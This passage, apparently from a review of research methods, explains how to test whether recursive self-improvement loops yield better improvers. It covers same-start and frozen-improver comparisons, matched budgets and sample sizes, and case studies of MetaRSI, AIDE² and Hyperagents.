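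Now suppose the state determines the improver, so that *I* = φ(*s*) for some function φ. Loops that change their improver only through their own accepted edits come close to this. Whenever such a run reaches a state, it tries one improver there and no other. The proof compares the real world with an imaginary one in which the choice of improver makes no difference:

*g̃*(*s*, *I*) = *g*(*s*, φ(*s*)) for every improver *I*

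The two worlds agree on every combination of state and improver that a run can reach. (The full proof makes the same substitution in the probabilities of each outcome, including the next state.) They therefore produce any given data with the same probability, however many runs the researcher makes and wherever they start. But all improvers are equally good in the imaginary world and may differ by any amount in the real one. In statistical terms, the data do not *identify* the difference.

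The paper gives a numerical example in which states A and B both score zero, and any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. A could be a program that needs a completely new method, and B a good program with a missing bracket. A run happens to use an earlier improver on A and a later one on B. The later improver appears to be better by 0.7, although the two are equally good.

| Combination | Seen in the run? | Gain if only the state matters | Gain if only the improver matters |
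|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver on A | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Earlier improver on B | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Later improver on A | No | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Later improver on B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both explanations fit the two combinations that the run shows, and they disagree only about the other two.

The result depends on each state always occurring with the same improver. If different runs happen to reach the same state with different improvers, the data will contain some of the missing combinations of state and improver. A researcher can also create these combinations on purpose, for example by randomly choosing which agent edits which in a system that keeps an archive of agents.

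### Starting both improvers from the same place

A *same-start comparison* tests the missing combinations. The researcher gives an earlier and a later improver identical copies of the starting material and equal budgets, then audits what each returns. In the example, running both improvers on A would give 0.1 for each if only the state mattered, or 0.1 for the earlier improver and 0.8 for the later one if only the improver mattered.

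The answer applies to the chosen starting program and may not hold for others, since a later improver might be better at refining good programs but worse at fixing broken ones. Chen and colleagues therefore want researchers to say whether their claim is about one starting program or an average over a stated set. To measure an average, researchers can run both improvers on every program in the set or randomly assign each program to one of the improvers.

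An improver can outperform its earlier version and still make programs worse. For example, if the earlier version lowers a program's score by 8 points and the later version lowers it by 3, the later version is 5 points better. For this reason, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots and other physical systems, calls for the revised procedure to produce a positive gain as well as outperform the old one.

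That paper also distinguishes three ways of measuring the gain: the final score at a fixed budget, the area under the learning curve, and the budget needed to reach a set score. These measures can rank two improvers differently. Suppose improver P climbs steadily from zero to 70% over its first 10 calls to the model and stays there. Improver Q climbs steadily from zero to 50% over its first 10 calls, then steadily to 80% by call 40. Q has the better final score, but P reaches 70% in 10 calls rather than 30. P also has the larger area under its curve, with an average score over the 40 calls of 61% against Q's 55%.

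An improver may also gather its own information, for instance by running a program to see where it fails. Giving both improvers the same failure logs tests how well they use information. Letting each collect its own logs, with equal resources, tests their combined ability to gather and use information.

### Running the whole loop with the improver frozen

A *frozen-improver comparison* runs the loop twice. In one run the improver can change, and in the other the original improver makes every revision. The researcher then compares the final systems to see whether letting the improver change was worthwhile over a run of that length.

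Scoring an improver by the programs it produces doesn't show that a later improver beats an earlier one from the same start, because the two runs soon have different programs to work on. If a benchmark tops out at 95%, both runs may end there even though the later improver needs half as many attempts, so comparing their final scores would miss a real improvement.

Comparing a changing improver with a fixed one can favor the changing one for reasons other than general skill. In the Darwin Gödel Machine run where the initial agent did all the editing, it succeeded less often as its descendants' code grew less like its own. An agent that edits itself always works on its own code, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with that code.

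### The best gain within *k* attempts

Zhang and colleagues define a measure called improvement@k for a single improver. Their system has a task agent, which does the tasks, and a meta agent, which edits agents. The measurement starts with a task agent *A* and a meta agent *M*:

1. *M* produces up to *k* new task agents by editing *A* or agents descended from it. *M* itself stays the same throughout.
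2. The researchers pick the new agent with the best score on a validation set.
3. They subtract *A*'s score on separate test tasks from the chosen agent's score on those tasks.

The measure shows how much one fixed improver can improve *A* in *k* attempts. Zhang and colleagues use *k* = 50.

Comparing two meta agents this way is a same-start comparison only if both start with the same task agent. If they start with different ones, a difference in results may come from the task agents. Zhang and colleagues' main transfer experiment moves the meta agent and task agent together, but a November 2026 version of the paper adds a test that separates them.

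The choice of *k* can also reverse the ranking. Suppose P's agents score about 5 points higher than *A* on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, while Q's agents are no better than *A* on average but have a standard deviation of 10 points. With one attempt, the expected gain is about 5 points for P and 0 for Q. With 50 independent attempts and an accurate validation score to pick the best agent, the expected gain is about 7 points for P and 22 for Q. A researcher should therefore set *k* to the number of attempts that people will make when they use the improver.

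### Equal budgets and identical starting material

All of these designs require deciding what counts as an equal budget. Two improvers that each make 50 proposals may use very different amounts of computation if one rereads the whole history before each proposal and the other reads only the current program. Chen and colleagues point out that an equal number of proposals doesn't guarantee equal tokens, training compute or time, and ask researchers to name the quantity they matched. The improvers should also use the same language model and tools, unless those are part of the test.

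Two improvers with the same limit on calls can use it differently. STOP's selected improver used three batches of prompts and the seed used one, both within the limit. The comparison shows which improver does better under that limit. Testing which makes better use of each call would require giving the seed three batches as well.

Whether the later improver is better is a separate question from how much computation was used to produce it. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, recommend matching the budgets of the paired runs and accounting for total resource use separately. Suppose a self-improvement run takes 10,000 model calls and produces an improver that needs 20 fewer calls per task than the seed for the same quality. The new improver is better from the first task, but it takes 500 tasks to save as many calls as the run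 used.

Both sides of the comparison have to start with identical material, and equal scores don't guarantee that, as states A and B show. Files, memory and saved solutions can all give one side a head start. In a system called SwarmRSI, for example, the experienced version brought parts of earlier solutions to the new tasks. Chen and colleagues initially classified the SwarmRSI experiment as a same-start comparison, but reversed that decision for this reason.

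Sometimes an exchange is impossible, for example when a later improver can't read an older program's file format. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends testing both improvers on whatever material they can share and reporting the restriction. A failed exchange alone isn't evidence that the later improver is worse.

### What STOP's test curve compares

Zelikman and colleagues ran the improver from each round on the noisy-parity task, always with the same weak starting program and the same limits, and measured the results on 50 new puzzles. They repeated the whole loop five times with GPT-4. The curve of these test scores from round to round is therefore a same-start comparison, and it shows that later versions were, on average, better at improving parity programs. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model, the same comparison showed a decline. Mixtral's decline was more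 gradual, partly because many of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

The curve does not show which version is better at improving an improver. The scores from the loop do not show this either, because the improver and its starting material always change together there.

To separate the two, a researcher could have the seed and the round-four version each rewrite the same starting improver, with the same model, limits and meta-utility. An audit would then measure how well the rewritten improvers do on new tasks. Repeating this with several starting improvers, some written by hand, would show whether the result depends on the starting improver. The test would also have to rule out copying, because a later version that returned its own source code would score well without showing any skill at revision.

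This test takes much more computation than the one for parity programs. If an improver tries ten rewrites of the improver it receives and tests each on five tasks, a single run of the test includes 50 further improver runs before the audit.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, make a similar distinction for robots. They require that what a system keeps from earlier improvements makes its next revision better, and that the improved improver then helps produce its own next improvement. They propose a two-round experiment to test this. None of the physical studies they reviewed had isolated a gain due to recursion.

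### How often researchers make these comparisons

Chen and colleagues also counted the designs that researchers use. Of the 173 papers in their October 2026 search, 114 reported results from a loop that kept changes, and claimed an improvement. They recorded 30 items from the full text of each of these 114 studies. Their main results concern the 90 that call their own system recursively self-improving.

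Of these 90 studies, 60% test the final system on tasks unused for any selection, but only 22% run the whole loop at least twice and audit the results. In 37% of the 90, the researchers match the budget of some baseline to that of the loop, though that baseline need not be an earlier improver. The authors of 26 studies claim that the improver itself got better, and they support the claim in different ways:

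| Comparison reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Same start, matched budget | 4 |
| Same start, budget not stated to be matched | 3 |
| Changing improver against a frozen one | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as with a frozen evaluator or a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

STOP's test curve is one of the four. The proposed method came out ahead in 22 of the 23 studies with any comparison. The exception is STOP, whose results differed between language models. Eight of the 20 well-known works that Chen and colleagues coded separately claim a better improver, and STOP is the only one of them with a matched same-start comparison.

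The census counts designs regardless of their results. Two of the 90 studies make a matched same-start comparison without claiming a better improver. One is the AIDE² study by Srikanth and colleagues, who reported that their comparison was inconclusive.

The percentages for all 90 studies are less reliable than the count of improver comparisons. A language model read each paper and proposed the first codes. A person who had not seen those codes then coded a random sample of 30 studies. The two sets of codes differed in 177 of 900 cases, and another reader, who didn't know the source of each code, chose the person's code in 174 of them. Judged by the final codes, about 19% of the first codes were wrong.

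The researchers then clarified their rules and recoded the affected items, again with AI assistance. Nobody individually checked most of the codes outside the sample, and those codes probably make the field look better than it is. Among the sampled studies presented as recursively self-improving, 45% used tasks kept out of selection and 14% audited repeated runs, compared with 60% and 22% in the full census.

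An independent coder examined every study that claimed a better improver and agreed with the earlier codes on the type of comparison in 81% of cases. The researchers adopted the independent codes and then applied their strict rule about identical starting material. They found a matched same-start comparison in 15% of the studies, but this share is uncertain because there were only 26 studies (95% interval 6% to 34%). Searching by phrase also missed similar work under other names.

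### How many runs a comparison needs

A well-designed comparison can still be too small. Let the *spread* be the standard deviation of an improver's results from run to run, and the *difference* be the true gap between two improvers. With *n* runs of each, the standard error of the measured gap is spread × √(2/*n*). The gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for *n* gives a standard formula, which Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, illustrate with examples from teaching:

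*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread / difference)² ≈ 16 × (spread / difference)²

For a spread of 10 points, which is plausible for a simple improver on parity, the formula gives these numbers:

| True difference between improvers | Runs of each improver |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 4 |
| 10 points | 16 |
| 5 points | 64 |
| 2 points | 400 |

The formula understates the smallest detectable difference in very small experiments because it treats the spread as known. With three runs of each improver, as in the AIDE² comparison, it gives 2.3 times the spread. The figure rises to about three times when the spread has to be estimated from the same few runs. An inconclusive result from such a small test doesn't show that two improvers are equally good.

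Researchers can reduce the number of runs by testing both improvers on the same starting programs and analyzing the difference in scores for each program. About 8 × (spread of those differences / average difference)² programs are then enough, plus a few more when that number is small. If the two improvers' scores on the same program have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 32 runs of each improver, one per program, instead of 64.

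What counts as a run depends on the claim. A researcher can show that one particular improver beats the seed by running both repeatedly, but showing that a loop tends to produce better improvers requires repeating the loop. Suppose someone runs a loop five times and tests each final improver 20 times. If half of the variation in the 100 scores comes from differences between the five improvers, the scores are only as informative as about ten independent ones. Naqvi and colleagues warn against the same mistake in education research, where students in one class are wrongly treated as independent of each other.

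Claims of accelerating improvement are even harder to test. Chen and colleagues ask for repeated same-start comparisons that show the improver's gains growing. Suppose each new improver used to beat the one before it by 5 points and now beats it by 7. The researcher has to detect a 2-point change between two measured differences, which takes four groups of runs and has twice the variance of a single difference. With a spread of 10 points, each group would need about 800 runs.

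## What direct comparisons of improvers have found

Three studies from 2026 ran two improvers on the same starting material. In MetaRSI, a revised improver produced a gain about 50% larger than the original's. In AIDE², an agent rewrote research agents about as well as the human-engineered agent that had discovered it. In Hyperagents, improvers evolved on other tasks raised a grading agent's accuracy from 0% to about 60%, while the original improver made almost no progress.

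Among studies claiming a better improver, Chen and colleagues found only two matched comparisons from the same starting point, besides those in MetaRSI and STOP. One compares a learned procedure for updating skills with its earlier version, and the other does the same for a retrained model that designs workflows. The later version did better in both.

### MetaRSI: two improvers on one released system

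In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. Their system, MetaRSI, can write new training examples based on the model's own attempts at tasks, edit the model's scaffold, or fine-tune its weights. A scheduler orders these steps and can rewrite the instructions for each one. A complete round, which the researchers call a term, ends with the release of an improved system.

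After each term, a meta agent reads the whole record, including which steps led to gains and how the budget was spent. It then revises the scheduler's instructions. The meta agent's own instructions stay fixed. The Qwen model fills every role, so no stronger model supplies ideas.

The researchers measured progress on four benchmarks: command-line tasks, software repairs, 100 hard science questions and 60 competition math problems. The first term raised the average score from 40% to 51%. Applying the same three kinds of change in an order fixed by hand gained 7.3 points instead of 10.9, so the scheduler's choices seem to matter.

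For the second term, the researchers made two copies of the released system. The original improver worked on one and the revised improver on the other, with equal limits on tokens, computing time and test runs. The original improver's copy gained 4.9 points and the revised improver's copy gained 7.2. The revised improver was ahead on all four benchmarks, by margins ranging from 1.6 points on the command-line tasks to 3.3 on the math problems, where that meant two more correct answers out of 60.

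Tan and colleagues say all their figures are averages over five independent runs, but give no spread for the 2.3-point difference. If the branches are treated as separate samples, five runs of each would be enough to reliably detect a difference this size only if the gain varied by about 1.1 points or less from run to run. All the runs also use the same model.

A larger problem is that the meta agent revised the improver after reading how this system had developed on these four benchmarks, so the new instructions may help mainly with this system. Trying both improvers on a system that neither had worked on would test this. The researchers also counted the meta agent's work under a separate budget, so the comparison doesn't show whether the revision was worth the resources it used.

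The two branches continued for three more terms, and the meta agent kept revising the improver in one of them. The combined figures for the third and fourth terms are calculated from the published totals.

| Term | Gain without revisions to the improver | Gain with revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared) | 10.9 points | 10.9 points |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
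| Total | 20.7 | 26.2 |

Tan and colleagues describe this as compounding because the gap between the branches widens every term. A single lasting improvement would also widen the gap every term, since an improver that always gained 50% more than its rival would keep pulling ahead without getting any better itself. The amount the revised branch added to its lead also fell, from 2.3 points in the second term to 0.7 in the fifth.

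In relative terms its advantage grew, from about 1.5 times the other branch's gain to twice as much. But the fifth-term gains are so small that a little noise could account for the change. The two improvers also worked on different systems from the third term on, so these terms don't compare them from the same starting point. Running the second-term and fifth-term improvers on the same released system would show whether the later revisions helped.

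Shrinking gains don't show that the improver was getting worse either. Tan and colleagues argue that the loop mostly rearranges abilities the model already has, so it should run out of easy gains. They saw a similar decline when six frontier models each improved their own scaffolds on the command-line tasks, with average gains of 7.3 points in the first term, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third.

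### AIDE²: better research agents from an unchanged improver

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a metric, and tries to raise the metric by growing a tree of candidate programs. It drafts new approaches, repairs programs that crash and refines promising ones. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. Each new version's grade is the average private score described earlier, a form of meta-utility.

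Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI started from a stripped-down agent. They graded it on training machine-learning models, solving contest-style optimization problems and improving agent scaffolds. In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own agent, built over two years by human engineers, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

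Five of the seven acceptances came at step 28 or later. If no rewrite had been better than the starting agent, chance would have produced about 1.3 acceptances in that stretch. Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in selection. ALE-Bench consists of optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of machine-learning research tasks. The WeatherBench 2 task is to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which is unlike any of the selection tasks. The table gives each agent's score and standard error.

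| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (10 tasks, 10 runs each) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (22 tasks, 3 runs each) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (1 task, 3 runs) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
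| FML-Bench (18 tasks, 3 runs each) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both discovered agents beat the starting agent on every benchmark. The agent from step 47 also beat the human-engineered agent on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench by clearly more than the error, and tied with it on FML-Bench. On WeatherBench 2, both discovered agents found nearly the same changes to the model's numerical methods in all three runs. The other two agents each found a comparable solution at most once.

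These results establish that the loop produced better research agents, but not that it produced a better improver of research agents. The human-engineered agent did all the rewriting, and the discovered agents were only the code it rewrote.

### The ignition test

In an experiment they call an ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues then let a discovered agent do the rewriting. They reason that self-improvement can only accelerate if the discovered agents run the outer loop better than the agent that discovered them. The agent from step 47 ran the loop in three runs, and the human-engineered agent ran it in three others. All six runs lasted 50 steps and started by rewriting the step-47 agent.

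The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent as the improver and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The discovered agent reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-engineered agent, so it may work faster. The researchers call both results inconclusive. They would need more runs and a test of each final agent on outside benchmarks, which they consider prohibitively expensive.

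If the final grades varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01, three runs of each agent would reliably detect only a gap of about 0.03 or more, which is 40% of the original loop's total gain over 99 rewrites. The loop also selected on these grades, so they are probably somewhat too high in both groups.

If the two agents really are equally good at rewriting agents, one plausible reason the discovered agent's lead on ordinary tasks didn't carry over is the type of budget. By the end of a run, the discovered agents' prompts were between 2.6 and 14 times shorter than the human-engineered agent's. With a fixed dollar budget, as on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, shorter prompts can leave money for more attempts. The ignition test instead gave both agents 50 steps regardless of cost. FML-Bench also limits steps instead of cost, and the discovered agents' lead there is well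 within the error.

The language model may matter too. The loop selected its agents while they ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, but in the original run the outer loop itself ran on the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. A better scaffold may help a more capable model less. When Srikanth and colleagues ran the final agent on Claude Fable 5, its lead over the starting agent on MLE-Bench fell to within one standard error, although it kept a lead on ALE-Bench.

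A tie would not show whether the loop had produced a better improver than the one it started from, because the ignition test compares a discovered agent with the human-engineered agent, not with the starting agent. The starting agent was worse than the human-engineered one on the selection tasks, and it may well be worse at rewriting agents too. If so, a discovered agent that tied with the human-engineered agent would be a better improver than the starting agent. This has not been tested, because the starting agent never ran the outer loop.

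### Hyperagents: moving an improver to a new kind of task

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an improver developed on some tasks could help with a different kind of task. They first ran their system five times on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. From each run, they took one agent whose descendants had improved a lot on those tasks and set it to work on grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems.

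A grader labels each solution incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct, and its score is the share of labels that match an expert's. The researchers report improvement@50, the measure described earlier, in which the improver stays fixed and has 50 iterations to produce a better grader.

The original improver had a median gain of zero over five runs, as did improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted by hand to the first two jobs. The transferred hyperagents gained 63 points (95% confidence interval: 54 to 63).

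Each improver was paired with the task agent it had evolved with, so the improvers didn't all have the same starting point. The result for the Darwin Gödel Machine is also hard to interpret, because its agents worked under a fixed procedure for generating instructions. That procedure, rather than the agents, may have caused the failure.

The test added in November 2026 separates the improver from the task agent. The researchers reviewed the code changes that had produced each transferred agent and undid either those affecting the task agent or those affecting the improver. They then repeated the test with each combination.

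| What the researchers transferred | Gain in each of five runs, in points | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Improver only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

The first and third rows can be compared fairly because they use the same initial task agent and the same number of iterations. Every transferred improver did far better than the best run of the original one. If the two kinds of improver were equally good, the chance of every transferred improver beating every run of the original would be 1 in 252.

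The five transferred improvers come from five separate runs of the loop, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. The researchers chose which agent to transfer using only scores on the earlier jobs, so the choice can't have inflated the gains on math grading. But they separated the code by file, so any helper code outside the task agent's file could have leaked through with the improver.

### How much of the gain is learning the output format

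The initial task agent scores zero on math grading because its answers aren't in the required format, so the scoring code can't parse them. The agent may still be able to judge fairly well whether a solution is correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in paper review, where they attribute the initial zero to an interface failure rather than a lack of ability.

Fixing the format alone would raise the score considerably. An agent that picked one of the four labels at random would score about 25%. ProofAutoGrader, a single prompt published with the benchmark, scores 67% on the same test tasks, slightly more than the transferred improvers achieved in 50 iterations. That prompt also contains a detailed marking guide, so it does more than fix the format. Still, correctly formatted answers from the underlying model could account for anywhere from 25 of the 63 points to nearly all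 of them.

The evaluation procedure makes this first step unusually important. Each new grader first attempts ten tasks and goes on to the full training set only if it gets at least one right. Until an improver fixes the format, every version scores zero, so the scores can't be used to tell which changes were useful. In each run, the improver seems either to get past this step or to fail at it. The original improver mostly stayed near zero, but it reached 56 points in one run with a transferred task agent.

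Longer runs support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues also let the whole system, including the improver, evolve on math grading for 200 iterations. It reached 61% when it started from the initial agent and 64% when it started from the transferred ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred improvers had already reached 63% in 50 iterations while staying fixed themselves. Their advantage therefore seems to be speed, since the original system eventually reaches about the same level.

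Learning a format can still take skill at improvement. The original improver gets a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the location of earlier evaluation results. The evolved improvers had added a memory for notes on what had worked and what had gone wrong, and code that tracks scores from one version to the next. An improver that can tell from its results that every answer is invalid has a skill that is useful for many tasks, but detecting an invalid format is much easier than improving a good grader.

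In one run, the researchers gave a transferred improver a starting task agent without the format problem, ProofAutoGrader, and let the system evolve for 200 iterations. The score rose from 67% to 70% on the 100 test tasks, and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark. These gains are far smaller than 63 points, and there was no matching run with the original improver to show how much the evolved improver helps once the answers are readable.

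### How the three comparisons differ

| | MetaRSI | AIDE² | Hyperagents (improver only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improver to beat | The original scheduler | An agent with two years of human engineering | An agent with a one-line instruction |
| Improver under test | The scheduler after one revision | An agent from step 47 of one run | Agents from five earlier runs |
| Starting material | A released system averaging 51% | The agent from step 47 | A grader scoring 0% |
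| Budget for each improver | Equal tokens, computing time and test runs | 50 steps | 50 iterations |
| Repeats | Averages over five runs | Three runs each | Five runs each |
| What it had to improve | A model and its scaffold | A research agent | A grader of math solutions |
| Result | 7.2 points against 4.9 | 0.780 against 0.782 | 62 points against 0 |

The gains can't be compared directly, because the tasks and scales differ. But the evolved improver's advantage is largest over the simplest existing improver, and it disappears against one that people had spent years developing. Evolution may quickly add basic practices, such as keeping records and checking why a program failed, but going beyond what good engineers already build in may be much harder. This is a guess, because there is only one study at each level of development.

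The repeats also support different claims. The results from the five improvers in Hyperagents show that the loop tends to produce better improvers. All three runs in AIDE² used the same discovered agent, so even a clear win would have been evidence only about that agent.

The studies also asked the improver to do different things. In Hyperagents it had to produce a good grader, and in MetaRSI a model and scaffold that answer questions and complete tasks. STOP's loop depends on a different ability, improving a program that itself improves programs. Of the three experiments, only the ignition test measures this ability, because a research agent is an improver and its grade is a kind of meta-utility. Three more 50-step runs, with AIDE²'s starting agent doing the rewriting, would give a first indication of whether the loop had increased that ability.
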